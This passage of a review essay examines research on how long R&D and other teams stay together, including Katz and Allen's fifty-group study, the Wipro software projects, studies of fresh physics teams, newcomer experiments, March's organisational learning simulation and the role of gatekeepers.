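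When a competitor later profits from one of those three good ideas, the rejection will look like not-invented-here syndrome. Most anecdotes about the syndrome are of this kind, because people remember the good idea that was rejected and forget the ninety-seven bad ones. Xerox could not fund everything PARC produced, so even unbiased executives would sometimes have dropped a project worth funding.

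The source of an idea can also be evidence of how useful it is likely to be. If development problems are more company-specific than research problems, as Katz and Tushman argued, a development team has better reason than a research team to pass over a university's suggestions without studying each one. The development team is biased only if it holds an outside idea to a tougher standard than the idea's origin warrants.

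Researchers could test for bias against outside ideas by giving two sets of engineers the same proposal and telling one set that it came from a colleague and the other that it came from a competitor. If the engineers know enough to judge the proposal on its content, the label should make no difference. A company could also look at how the ideas it adopted turned out. If 80% of its adopted outside ideas succeeded and only 50% of its inside ones did, it was probably holding outside ideas to a higher standard and rejecting some that were better than its own. The averages could mislead if the outside ideas included more that were obviously good, but they would be better evidence of bias than a count of conversations or citations.

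A team's low opinion of outsiders may also become outdated. Hussinger and Wastyn summarise Mehrwald's 1999 survey of 140 R&D managers and scientists in large German companies, which linked the syndrome both to bad experiences with outside knowledge and to a lack of experience with it. Bad experiences justify caution, at least for a while, but a lack of experience gives a team no evidence about outsiders.

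Suppose the share of good outside ideas rises from three in a hundred to ten because a neighbouring field has advanced. Checking all of them would still take 200 days but would now save 300. A team that ignores outside ideas will not notice the change, because it learns the success rate only by checking some of them. Its original judgement may have been correct, and reached without contempt for outsiders, but after seven years on the same project the team would be acting on old information.

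## Later studies of team stability: pooled results, software projects and scientific papers

Managers in Katz and Allen's study gave their lowest ratings to the groups that had been together longest, but research on teams in general mostly favours keeping people together. *Team tenure and team performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues, 2020) combined 622 effect sizes (standardised measures, such as correlations, of how strongly two things are related) from 169 studies and found that teams with longer tenure tended to perform better. Only some of those effect sizes relate tenure to performance, and the others relate it to how teams work.

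### Three meanings of team tenure

Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues separated three ideas that earlier research had treated as one. Additive tenure combines the time each member has served. Collective tenure is the time the members have worked together. Tenure dispersion is how much the members differ in tenure.

Suppose two engineers joined a project ten years ago and a third joined last year. Their additive tenure, calculated as an average, is seven years. Their collective tenure, on the strictest reading, is one year, because that is how long all three have worked together. The dispersion of their tenures, measured by the standard deviation, is 4.2 years.

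Higher values of all three went with better performance. To rank them, Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues used relative weights analysis, which takes the variation that overlapping predictors explain together and divides it among them. Additive tenure received the largest share. This sharpens the conflict with the fifty-group study, because Katz's group longevity is an additive measure.

The result for dispersion matters for staffing, because replacing people one at a time produces more dispersion than hiring a whole team at once. Katz found no clear relationship between dispersion and ratings, but with fifty groups he could have detected only a fairly strong one. The pooled evidence is better on this point and mildly favours replacing people one at a time.

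The pooled studies also suggest how tenure might help. Additive tenure worked mainly through the team's knowledge, such as a shared grasp of the task and of who is good at what. Collective tenure worked through motivation and feeling, and dispersion worked through what members do, such as how they coordinate. *New product development team performance*, a separate meta-analysis, found that tenure affects product development teams through cohesion, or how closely members stick together. It also recommended checking whether too much cohesion does harm, especially to a product's market success.

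### Where the line bends

Team tenure seems to have a curved relationship with creative work, which a single average correlation cannot show. *Building Blocks of Idea Generation and Implementation in Teams* (Byron, Keem and colleagues, 2022) found this curve by pooling only studies of creativity and innovation: 134 field studies with 11,353 teams, and 35 studies with 2,485 student teams.

A curvilinear relationship can be a hump or a U. Katz and Allen expected a hump in performance as team tenure increased. *Nonlinear effects of team tenure on team psychological safety climate* (2016), a study of 115 R&D teams, starts from theories that predict a U for psychological safety, members' shared sense that they can speak up without being punished. According to these theories, new and long-standing teams feel safer than teams in the middle.

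Byron and colleagues also found that teams were more creative when their leaders supported their autonomy. Katz advised managers to direct more and consult less, but only in groups over five years old. The pooled figure averages over teams of every age, so the finding and the advice can both hold. A breakdown by age would show whether supportive leadership stops helping in long-serving teams. Byron and colleagues also noted how little research there is on member turnover, so there is little direct evidence on how creative teams respond to changes in membership.

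Xie, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *The curvilinear relationship between team familiarity and team innovation*, studied 68,933 R&D teams in electrical engineering and found that teams whose members were moderately familiar with each other were the most innovative. They attribute the lower innovation of highly familiar teams to habitual routines, because a team that keeps working in the same way stops questioning its methods.

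The sample is more than a thousand times larger than Katz and Allen's, so the hump is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be too small to matter. With 68,933 teams, even a correlation of 0.0075 would be statistically significant, though it would explain less than one part in ten thousand of the variation. To decide whether to break up a team, a manager would need to know how far innovation falls beyond the peak.

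Xie and colleagues also found that external learning, meaning what a team learns from people outside it, moderates the curve. This finding is more relevant to not-invented-here syndrome, because if isolation harms old teams, external learning should make a difference. But "moderates" could mean that external learning flattens the curve or that it makes the peak more pronounced, and only the first would support Katz and Allen's account.

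### Software projects at Wipro

The most detailed case for familiarity comes from Wipro, a software services firm based in Bangalore. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, used the firm's records to determine who had worked together before each project began. Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, later described the study for managers and put the sample at 1,004 development projects with 11,376 employees. *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams*, a strategy+business summary of the 2007 working paper, gives 1,015 projects, a negligible difference.

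Huckman, Staats and Upton measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together in the previous three years. A team of five has ten pairs. If two pairs have shared three earlier projects each, four have shared one each, and four have shared none, the total is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10. Dividing by ten pairs gives a familiarity of 1.0.

Teams with 50% more familiarity had 19% fewer software defects and deviated 30% less from their budgets. At that rate, a project that would have overspent by 10% would overspend by 7%. The researchers also looked at whether teams met their deadlines, but the 2013 article gives no separate figure for that.

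Huckman and Staats report that familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of either the members or the project managers. Years at the firm had no consistent relationship with performance, although experience in a particular role, such as managing a project, was associated with better results. Katz similarly found that time on the project predicted the fifty groups' ratings better than age or years with the company. Both studies suggest that time spent with particular colleagues matters in its own right, though their findings differ on whether it helps.

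In some respects the Wipro evidence is stronger than Katz and Allen's. It covers twenty times as many projects, the researchers measured familiarity before the work began, and defects are easier to count than technical performance is to judge. Its main weakness is that people are not reunited on teams at random. Suppose half of all new pairs of programmers work well together, and managers reunite 80% of the good pairs but only 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 pairs, they reunite 40 good and 20 bad. Two thirds of the familiar pairs are then good, compared with half of the new ones, even though no pair improved by working together. How much of the Wipro result comes from such choices depends on how managers assigned people.

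The measure is also poorly suited to the groups Katz and Allen worried about. Because it covers only the previous three years, it can't distinguish people who have worked together for three years from those who have done so for ten. It counts occasions of working together, so a group that has spent seven years on a single project might have a count of one or zero. The study therefore supports reuniting people who have worked together before, but it does not test whether they should stay on the same problem for a decade.

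### Why familiar teams might do better

Huckman and Staats give five reasons familiarity helps. Members learn when and how to communicate, and carry that over to the next project. They learn who knows what. They can respond more easily when a customer changes the requirements, and they can combine their separate knowledge into new solutions. A rival also can't copy the team's ability by hiring one person away.

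Katz described team members' knowledge of one another's expertise as a danger, because engineers may stop consulting colleagues when they think they already know what those colleagues know. Huckman and Staats think the same knowledge saves time, because a team that knows whom to ask finds the answer sooner. Both may be right at different times. In the first years, a member who learns who the polymer expert is will consult her more, but in the eighth year he may assume he already knows what she would tell him.

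A second study at the firm, *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams*, examined teams whose members had different kinds of experience. Huckman and Staats report that these teams generally performed worse as experience became more diverse, but that highly familiar teams could benefit from the diversity. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, which uses three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had gained it working in the same location. One of the two also studied audit and consulting teams with Heidi Gardner and Francesca Gino, and found that clients rated highly familiar teams 10% better.

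The other evidence Huckman and Staats collect is more mixed. They cite research showing that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day flying together, but that figure means little without the share of all flights that fall on a first day. If airlines reshuffled crews so often that this share was 70%, the risk would be barely higher than average. A NASA study they cite is more persuasive because it compares errors directly. It found that tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not.

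In professional basketball, familiar teams threw fewer bad passes, but teams with too much familiarity made more errors, perhaps because their opponents could predict their moves. This pattern has nothing to do with contempt for outsiders, so a similar rise and fall in the performance of laboratory teams is weak evidence for any particular cause.

Huckman and Staats doubt that their findings carry over to research. Most of the evidence, they note, comes from sophisticated but fairly routine work such as surgery and auditing. Familiarity may not drive performance in an R&D group at a consumer products company, where fresh perspectives might outweigh the trust that familiarity builds. They also say that in some settings people who work together too long seem to become stale. They leave the question open, and they can't answer it with their own data, which come from software services.

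### Sales groups followed for five years

*The preventative benefit of group diversification on group performance decline* (Li, Shemla and Wegge, 2021) followed the same groups over time, unlike Katz and Allen's study. It used personnel records from 2004 to 2008 for 279 sales groups, with 3,277 people in all, at a large German financial consulting company. Of these groups, 228 existed in all five years.

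A pension reform in 2005 changed the tax laws and forced the company to withdraw one of its most successful products. Li, Shemla and Wegge scored each consultant's commission against the company's average in the previous year, then averaged the scores for each group. The average group score fell from 1.15 in 2004 to 0.67 in 2008. Over the same period, the consultants' average time with the company rose from 4.4 to 7.2 years.

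Li and colleagues compared groups using a latent growth model, which in effect fits a straight line to each group's five yearly values of each variable and tests whether the slopes are related. Performance fell across nearly the whole company, but it fell a little less in groups whose average tenure rose faster. A comparison of only the first and last years would have missed this difference and shown only that performance fell as tenure grew.

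The benefit was modest. If the published coefficient of 0.02 is in the original units, a group whose average tenure grew by one extra year each year lost 0.02 points less per year, about a sixth of the average group's yearly loss of 0.12 points. Li and colleagues report the coefficient as significant at the 1% level, although their *t* value of 2.31 corresponds to about 2% on a two-sided test.

They were more interested in what happens when a group's members become more different from one another in tenure. Performance declined less in groups whose tenure dispersion grew faster, though chance alone would produce such a result with a probability of 7%. The benefit was smaller when the group was also growing in size. To estimate its practical importance, they multiply an average increase in dispersion of 27.54% by 0.03 and report 8.26% of performance decline prevented, but the correct product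 is 0.83%.

The direction of cause is uncertain here too. Consultants live on commission, so they are more likely to stay in a group whose sales are holding up, which raises its average tenure. Li, Shemla and Wegge tested a reversed model in which changes in performance predict changes in the group's composition. It fitted the data somewhat worse than their preferred model and just missed their standard on one of the two measures of fit, but a slightly worse fit is a weak reason to reject that direction of cause.

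The study is limited as evidence about project groups for two reasons. Its records give time with the company, and a consultant with ten years' service may have only just joined the group. Katz and Allen found a weak positive relationship between company tenure and performance in their fifty groups once they held project tenure constant, so the two studies are compatible. The sales groups were also only loosely teams, because each consultant handled most deals alone. Differences between groups accounted for 13% of the variation in individual results in 2004 and only 0.3% in 2008.

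Still, Li and colleagues' study is the only one of these that follows the same groups over several years, and they found no sign that growing tenure speeds up decline. But their model included only linear effects, so they could not have detected a group that improved until its sixth year and then got worse.

### Fresh teams in physics

The fifty-group study included only twelve research groups, so it provides little evidence about original research. Published papers provide far more cases, since a paper's coauthors are a team and earlier papers show who had worked together. In *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (2020), Zeng, Fan and colleagues analysed 482,566 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2010 and matched them to 236,884 scientists.

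They defined a team's freshness as the share of its members who had never published with any other member. If four people write a paper and only two of them have published together before, freshness is 0.5. If the other two had also published with each other, freshness would be zero, although four of the six possible pairs would be working together for the first time. Fully fresh teams made up 54% of two-author teams but only 4.6% of eight-author teams.

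To measure originality, Zeng and colleagues used an index called disruption, which depends on how later papers cite the one in question:

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If three later papers cite only the paper, one cites both and one cites only the references, D is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers start from the paper and no longer go back to earlier work.

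Disruption rose with freshness in papers with two, four and eight authors. Zeng and colleagues also measured how widely each paper's influence spread between fields, using the share of successive citing papers with no other reference in common. This share also rose with freshness. They found consistent results in about two million computer science papers and almost 60,000 papers in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*.

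The pattern held when Zeng and colleagues compared teams whose members had published similar numbers of papers. They needed this comparison because scientists with few papers have had fewer chances to meet, so fresh teams may tend to consist of beginners. Among equally fresh teams, those whose members had started publishing more recently wrote more disruptive papers.

The advantage of fresh teams was greater in larger teams. For papers in general, disruption falls as the number of authors grows, but among fully fresh teams it rose. Zeng and colleagues suggest that large teams may look unoriginal mainly because they seldom consist of people who have not worked together before.

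They also separated new people, who had never worked with anyone on the team, from new pairings, in which two members had not worked together although each might know others on the team. Among teams with the same share of new people, having more new pairings was associated with little or no difference in disruption. If that reflects cause and effect, a laboratory that wants to refresh a team gains more from adding one outsider than from reshuffling people who already belong to the same circle. Experiments that deliberately change a team's members test this more directly.

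Papers by fresh teams received fewer citations in the ten years after publication, but the gap disappeared among teams with similar productivity. Disruption was almost unrelated to citations, with a correlation of 0.05. On this evidence, fresh teams write papers that break more sharply with earlier work, but other physicists do not use those papers more often.

### How far to trust the freshness result

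Zeng and colleagues present the differences mainly as plotted curves and significance tests, and with samples this large a statistically significant difference may still be tiny. They also acknowledge that an unusual idea may lead to a fresh team, since a physicist may have the idea first and then look for new collaborators who can help with it.

The index may also favour fresh teams because of gaps in the citation data. If the data cover only the society's own journals, they leave out the chemistry papers that a physics paper cites. Later papers that cite both the physics paper and those chemistry papers will be counted as citing the physics paper alone, which raises its score. A team of strangers from different fields is probably more likely to write such a paper. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the computer science data came from a different kind of source and gave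 consistent results.

Publication data leave out teams that failed to produce a paper, so they only allow a comparison of successful fresh teams with successful old ones. In Katz and Allen's study, managers also rated the teams that failed, and their ratings varied most among the newest groups. Fresh teams may fail more often but produce more original work when they succeed. This would reconcile the two studies, though neither contains the data to check it.

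Freshness also provides little information about teams that have existed for years, because two authors score zero on both their second joint paper and their fiftieth. *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025) points out that most empirical studies treat teams as closed, although members of lasting teams publish with other people too. Two people who have worked together for twenty years may each have a dozen other collaborators, so an old team is not necessarily isolated.

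### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using the same name for different measures. The table below shows how five of these measures would score ten engineers who started a project on the same day, have stayed on it, and published one joint paper in the first year.

| Measure | After one year | After seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the project (Katz and Allen) | 1 year | 7 years |
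| Collective tenure (Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues) | 1 year | 7 years |
| Average time with the company (Li and colleagues) | 1 year or more | 7 years or more |
| Occasions of working together in the past three years (Huckman and colleagues) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Freshness (Zeng and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |

The Wipro and physics studies compare strangers with people who have worked together at least once, a difference at the young end of Katz's scale. Their measures give the same score to a new team and to one past Katz and Allen's five-year mark, so neither study can confirm or contradict a decline after five years.

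The range of tenure studied could also explain why the pooled correlation is positive. In Katz and Allen's laboratory, the correlation between tenure and rating was roughly +0.3 among the thirty groups averaging under 3.5 years, estimated from the band averages, and −0.39 among the thirty groups averaging at least 2.5 years. A researcher could therefore have found either result there, depending on which groups they studied. If most of the pooled studies covered teams in their first few years, the correlation would be positive even if all of those teams later declined. Xie and colleagues provide some direct support for this explanation, having found a bend within a single large sample. Whether it accounts for the pooled result is a guess until someone sorts the studies by the age of their teams.

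Differences in the type of work are a popular explanation but have less support. Familiarity plausibly helps routine work and hurts inventive work, and the two large meta-analyses fit this pattern, with a positive link for performance in general and a curved one for creativity. But they pooled different sets of studies, so something other than the work could explain the contrast. The fifty groups were all in one laboratory, where longevity was linked to lower ratings about as strongly in technical service as in development. The link was stronger in research, but that result rests on only six groups. Technical service is probably closer to Wipro's projects than research is, so its ratings should have declined least with longevity if the type of work were decisive.

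The choice of outcome is the best-supported explanation for the studies' different results, because Zeng and colleagues measured two outcomes on the same papers. Fresh teams did better on disruption but no better on citations once productivity was equal. Managers could therefore staff their laboratories differently based on the same data, depending on whether they value original or widely used work. The Wipro study measured defects and budgets, which favor teams that do a known job well. Katz and Allen's managers combined schedule, cost and innovativeness in one score, so it is unclear which of these the old groups did badly on. The old groups may have kept to their budgets but stopped inventing, which would agree with both the Wipro study and the physics study, but this is only a guess.

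Who decides whether a team stays together may matter as much as any of these. Successful scientists can choose to write another paper together, and a software firm can reunite a team that delivered on time. In both cases success would keep teams together and make old teams look good. If a corporate laboratory broke up its strong groups and left the weak ones alone, old teams would look bad. These two kinds of selection could produce the whole disagreement even if time together had no effect. None of these studies randomly assigned people to stay or leave, so none can rule this out.

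None of these studies measured what a team thought of outsiders either, so they test the effects of stability and provide little evidence about the syndrome itself. Their most relevant evidence concerns contact with outsiders. Hulsheger et al. (2009) pooled 104 studies of innovation in teams and found that communication with outsiders was among its strongest correlates, at between 0.4 and 0.5, while the team's composition and structure had weaker links. If a long-lived team does badly because it has stopped talking to outsiders, one that keeps talking to them should continue to perform well, and its managers would not need to change its membership. Xie and colleagues' finding on external learning is the closest to a test of this in R&D teams, but it does not establish that talking to outsiders protects an old team.

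## Rotation, newcomers and gatekeepers: the remedies that have been tested

If project groups do worse because the same people have stayed in them too long, a company can rotate some of them out and bring in others. Katz and Allen recommended this in April 1980 and thought their data on fifty groups supported it. Eight months later, Katz withdrew the evidence that bore most directly on how to rotate people. Psychologists have since run controlled experiments on how newcomers affect a group, but they used small groups assembled for the experiments. The groups in the best-designed studies therefore least resemble a team that has spent seven years on one problem.

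### How much should tenures differ?

Katz and Allen expected groups that steadily took in a few newcomers to do best. They tested this with the standard deviation of members' project tenures, reasoning that a group that changes its people gradually will contain both veterans and recent arrivals. In the smoothed data, ratings were highest where the standard deviation was about three years. Groups whose members had nearly equal or very unequal tenures did worse. The pattern held across all fifty groups and among the longer-serving groups alone.

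This is hard to reconcile with their finding that ratings were best at an average tenure of two to four years. In the group of ten that replaces its longest-serving member every year, the standard deviation of tenures is 2.9 years, almost exactly the recommended spread. But for half of every year the group's average tenure is over five years, the range where ratings were lowest.

A group can combine the recommended spread of tenure with a lower average only if it has a few veterans among many newcomers. For example, a group of eight people with one year on the project and two with eight and a half years has an average tenure of 2.5 years and a standard deviation of 3.0. This mix has little in common with what gradual turnover produces.

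In December Katz identified a probable source of the pattern. Groups with a higher average tenure also tended to have more varied tenures (the correlation between the mean and standard deviation was 0.51). When everyone has joined within the past year, tenures can't differ by more than a year, while an older group can include both veterans and recruits. The newest and oldest groups had the lowest ratings, and they tended to have the smallest and largest spreads, respectively. Ratings would therefore rise and then fall as the spread increased, even if the spread itself had no effect.

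To separate the two, Katz calculated each group's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of tenure divided by its mean. It is 0.64 for the group with yearly replacement just after a newcomer arrives, and 1.2 for the group with two veterans. Katz found no clear relationship between this measure and the ratings, either across the fifty groups or within any band of average tenure. He also tried measures of how lopsided and how peaked the tenures were, without success.

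His correction is also flawed because it treats small differences in a new group like large ones in an old group. A group with an average tenure of six months and a standard deviation of six months scores 1.0, as does one with an average of five years and a standard deviation of five years, although only the second has any veterans. The null result is therefore weak evidence that dispersion doesn't matter, and the later pooled studies found a small positive link between dispersion and performance. Katz suggested comparing the tenure of particular people instead, such as managers and their subordinates or different specialists.

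Still, the data on the fifty groups give no reason to prefer replacing people one at a time over replacing them together. The remaining support for rotation is that groups with a high average tenure were rated low and newcomers lower the average.

### Katz's staffing advice and its price in people

In his 1982 essay for managers, Katz advises companies to add new members to project groups regularly, to keep average tenure below the level where problems start. He thinks preventing these problems is easier than fixing them. If a group's average tenure is already high, he suggests moving some of the long-serving professionals to other projects. Newcomers bring ideas, and their questions can lead veterans to reconsider options they dismissed years ago. He adds that this works only if the group does not press newcomers too hard to conform.

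He also wants managers to calculate the figure. Personnel files usually give an employee's age and years with the company, but seldom the time spent on the present project. Calculating it is the easiest of his suggestions to carry out, and managers would then at least know which groups to look at.

Rotation itself costs more, because holding a group's average tenure steady takes a constant flow of people. For a group of ten, the flow depends on who goes:

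| Average tenure to maintain | Departures per year if the longest-serving member always goes | Departures per year if leaving does not depend on tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 years | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 1 | 2 |

Transferring the longest-serving members lowers a group's average tenure with the fewest moves, but it removes the people who know most about the project. Transferring people regardless of tenure spreads the loss, but a group of ten kept at an average of three years would have about three members in their first year at any time. Katz wrote that an engineer may need a year or more to settle into a new group.

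A manager could also add newcomers without moving anybody, but to hold average tenure at three years the group would have to grow by a third every year. Katz acknowledges that rotation is not always possible, especially in companies that are hardly growing. For old groups that must keep their people, he instead recommends a more directive manager.

Neither Katz nor Allen added newcomers to a long-serving team and recorded what happened, so the most important advice for such a team, to move some of its veterans, rests on reasoning alone.

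### Experiments with newcomers

In one experiment in *Old wine in a new bottle*, Choi and Thompson (2005) gave 33 groups of three people two creative tasks in succession. After the first task, about half the groups swapped one member with another group, and the rest stayed the same. The groups with a newcomer came up with more ideas, and more kinds of ideas. A second experiment gave the same result.

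Because Choi and Thompson chose at random who moved, staffing decisions can't explain the result, as they might in the field studies. In the second experiment, groups gained more from newcomers who had produced many ideas in the earlier task, and these newcomers also made the remaining members more creative. A company that rotates the people it can most easily spare should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

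Jarrett (2007), in *Mixing your teams up is key to group creativity*, describes a similar experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Margaret Ormiston. People in teams that stayed together found them friendlier and more comfortable than people in newly formed teams did, but the newly formed teams were better at producing ideas. Team members would therefore probably say no if a manager asked whether they wanted to be rotated.

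The members of these groups had been together for only one task, so unlike an old project group, they had no routines, past decisions or reputation to defend. A newcomer might do more good in an old group, which has more to unlearn, or the veterans might ignore the newcomer. The experimenters also counted ideas, whereas an R&D group has to choose one and make it work. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Choi and Thompson cautioned that changing a real team can cause conflict between its members and that creativity is not always a group's aim.

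In an experiment published in 2005, Aimee Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine tested when groups adopt a newcomer's ideas. They moved one person from one work group to another, and that person brought along a routine for making the group's product. Groups were more willing to adopt a newcomer's better routine if they shared a "superordinate identity" with the newcomer, meaning that both belonged to and identified with some larger unit.

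In a follow-up, *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, Kane also varied how easily a group could see that the routine was good. Shared identity made the most difference when the routine's merits were hard to see. People will copy a better method from a stranger if they can see its advantage within minutes, but if the advantage takes months to appear, they have to take it on trust, and they trust someone they regard as one of their own. The advantages of new research ideas usually appear slowly, so rotation within a company should transfer them better than hiring from a competitor would. However, this is an extrapolation from small laboratory groups, and rotation within a company brings in fewer new ideas.

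Newcomers also disturb a group's knowledge of who knows what. Psychologists call this knowledge, and the habits of using it, a transactive memory system. Lewis and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, studied laboratory groups in which part of the membership changed. The remaining members kept using the division of expertise they had built up with their former colleague, and performance suffered.

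If an electronics specialist leaves a project group and a software specialist replaces her, the veterans may keep bringing electronics questions to her successor, who can't answer them, and not think to ask him about software. A group of strangers would at least know that they had to find out who is good at what. If this happens in industry, it probably does more harm in a long-standing group, whose members have had years to settle into their roles.

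Some groups may cope with turnover better because of how their members communicate. According to *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, the effect of a departure depends on how many direct links members have with each other and how much of their communication runs through one central person. In a group with a central person, a newcomer needs to get to know only that colleague before becoming useful, but the group struggles if the central person leaves.

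The best field evidence on the disruption comes from *Team Turnover and Task Conflict*, which followed 74 health-care teams over time and accounted for the competence of departing members. Turnover was less likely to go with rising task conflict (disagreement about the work itself) in teams whose members had been in the organisation longer. This suggests that experienced teams can absorb newcomers without much trouble. But a team can also avoid such disagreement by ignoring its newcomers, and Katz hoped that newcomers would provoke it.

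### March's simulation: why newcomers who know less can help

In the experiments, the best newcomers brought talent or a better method. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a computer model in which newcomers can improve an organisation even though they know less than the people they replace. He calls the organisation's official beliefs its code, and lets the members and the code learn from each other. The model works as follows:

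1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is either +1 or −1. The computer sets them at random, and nobody in the organisation can observe them directly.
2. Each of 50 members starts with a belief about every fact, which is equally likely to be right, wrong or blank. The code starts blank on every fact.
3. In each period, wherever the code has a belief that a member does not share, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁. This is the speed of socialization.
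4. In the same period, the code moves towards the majority view among those members who are right about more facts than it is. It changes its belief about a fact with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^k, where *p*₂ is the code's speed of learning and k is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code on that fact, minus the number who agree.

If *p*₂ is 0.5 and four better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact while one agrees, k is 3 and the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. March ran each version of the model 80 times and averaged the results.

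Members and the code grow more alike until they agree about every fact, including those they have wrong. Learning then stops, because the code can improve only by copying members who disagree with it. Under these rules, if a fact later changed, no member would believe the new truth and the organisation could not discover it. The organisation becomes as closed as the group in the engineers' folklore, even though nobody in the model thinks badly of outsiders.

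Fast socialization makes members agree with the code sooner. Suppose *p*₁ is the chance that a member who disagrees with the code adopts its view in a given period. If the code's view doesn't change, the chance that the member still disagrees after five periods is one in 100,000 when *p*₁ is 0.9, and 59% when *p*₁ is 0.1. Slow learners keep their own beliefs long enough for the code to learn the good ones. March found that organisations ended with by far the most knowledge when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly from it.

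He then let members leave and replaced them with recruits. According to a reader's summary of the article, *Exploration and Exploitation* (2015), moderate turnover raised the organisation's knowledge when socialization was fast, but more turnover always lowered it when socialization was slow.

This follows from the model's rules. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 facts. A recruit with random beliefs is right about ten of them on average, including two of the six that the code has wrong. The code can't learn from him yet, because he is right about fewer facts. But if he picks up the code's 24 correct beliefs and keeps one correct belief of his own where the code is wrong, he is right about 25 facts and the code can learn the extra one. Most recruits lose their own correct beliefs before this can happen, so the code needs a steady supply of recruits. Where socialization is slow,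 many members already hold correct beliefs that the code lacks, and turnover mostly replaces knowledgeable members with less knowledgeable ones.

Katz's condition that groups should not press newcomers to conform is consistent with March's model, in which organisations learn most when they socialize newcomers slowly and tolerate disagreement. Such organisations need little turnover. Rotation helps in the model when newcomers conform quickly, because turnover can substitute for tolerance of disagreement. A manager considering rotation would need to know how long newcomers in a given group keep disagreeing.

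*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* added several features of real organisations to March's model and found that a low level of turnover was beneficial and offset some of the harm from fast socialization. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from each other and hold knowledge that can't be written down. They report that their results both extend and qualify March's conclusions.

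Managers can't convert the "moderate" turnover in March's model into a number of transfers per year, because the model's periods don't correspond to any length of real time. The model also leaves out the disruption that Lewis and colleagues observed, since simulated recruits start work at once and nobody has to learn what they are good at. But real newcomers may bring outside knowledge instead of random beliefs, which would make rotation more valuable than in the model.

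### Gatekeepers

A group may also stay informed without changing its members if one of them follows outside developments for the rest. Katz and Tushman examined this in *External Communication and Project Performance* (July 1979), using conversation logs from the laboratory that housed the fifty groups. They defined a gatekeeper as someone in the top fifth of the staff both for conversations within the department and for conversations outside the company. They found gatekeepers in 20 projects and none in 40.

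Katz and Tushman argue that a group working on a local problem develops its own vocabulary and its own way of framing the work. This makes talk within the group quick and accurate, but the group and outsiders misunderstand each other. A gatekeeper knows both languages, learns what is happening elsewhere and puts it in terms that colleagues can use. The argument also suggests that old groups might lose touch without feeling contempt for outsiders, because if a group's private shorthand grows with the years its members spend together, talking to anyone else becomes more work.

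Projects with gatekeepers were rated higher than those without only when their tasks depended on the company's own circumstances. Among research projects, those with gatekeepers were rated lower. The 1980 journal version, *External Communication and Project Performance*, distinguishes two ways to link a project to the outside: gatekeepers for company-specific work, and direct contact by all members for work that outsiders readily understand. Katz thought technical service projects were a partial exception, because their technology changes slowly enough for ordinary managers to keep people informed.

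Katz and Tushman also asked how gatekeepers help. They might pass on what they hear, or they might teach colleagues to deal with outsiders themselves. If gatekeepers only relay information, their colleagues' own outside conversations should remain unproductive. The evidence favoured teaching, because gatekeepers appeared to make their colleagues' external communication more effective. A group with a good gatekeeper may therefore rely less on that person to relay outside information.

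The definition of a gatekeeper is rough. If internal and external communication were unrelated, about 14 of the 345 professionals (4%) would be in the top fifth for both by chance. Katz and Tushman must have found at least 20, one for each project with a gatekeeper, which is only modestly more. Some of their gatekeepers may have been people who talked a lot to everyone. The study also uses the same laboratory and the same managers' ratings as Katz and Allen's, so it does not independently confirm their results. Successful projects may also attract well-connected engineers.

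None of the five development groups with an average tenure of at least five years had a gatekeeper, and Katz and Allen thought gatekeepers mattered most in development work. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because only one project in three had a gatekeeper, and five projects picked at random would all lack one about 13% of the time. The long-serving groups also logged fewer conversations, and people qualify as gatekeepers by logging many, so the absence of gatekeepers may just be another measure of the same low level of communication.

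Katz offered two possible explanations for the lack of gatekeepers in old groups. The groups may have had nobody capable of the role, or they may have had someone who could no longer fill it once everybody else had stopped talking. A company could supply a gatekeeper in the first case, but in the second it would have to get the group talking again. Katz wondered whether old groups would benefit from an assigned gatekeeper or would "collude to ignore" him, and wrote that his data could not settle the question.

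The gatekeepers Katz and Tushman observed took on the role informally, alongside their own technical work, so an appointed gatekeeper might have the title without the contacts. The role also takes time, and it makes the group depend on one person for outside knowledge. Most gatekeepers are also project supervisors, so a company that rotates its supervisors may cut the outside links it hopes to strengthen.

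### The price of a mixed team

Rotation and outside hiring both make a group's members less alike. In *Demography and Design* (1992), Ancona and Caldwell studied the effects of diversity in members' specialties and in their time with the organisation, using 409 people in 45 new product teams at five high-technology companies.

Teams with a wider mix of specialties talked more with marketing, manufacturing and top management, the kind of contact that Katz and Allen's long-standing groups lacked. Managers rated teams that talked more with outsiders as more innovative. Teams whose members differed more in tenure had clearer goals and priorities, and teams with clearer goals and priorities rated their own overall performance higher.

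Even so, diversity lowered performance overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of diversity raises outside communication by 0.3 units, and that each unit of communication raises performance by 0.4. Diversity then adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to performance through communication. If it also lowers performance by 0.25 in other ways, perhaps because people with little in common find it harder to work together, the net effect is 0.12 − 0.25 = −0.13.

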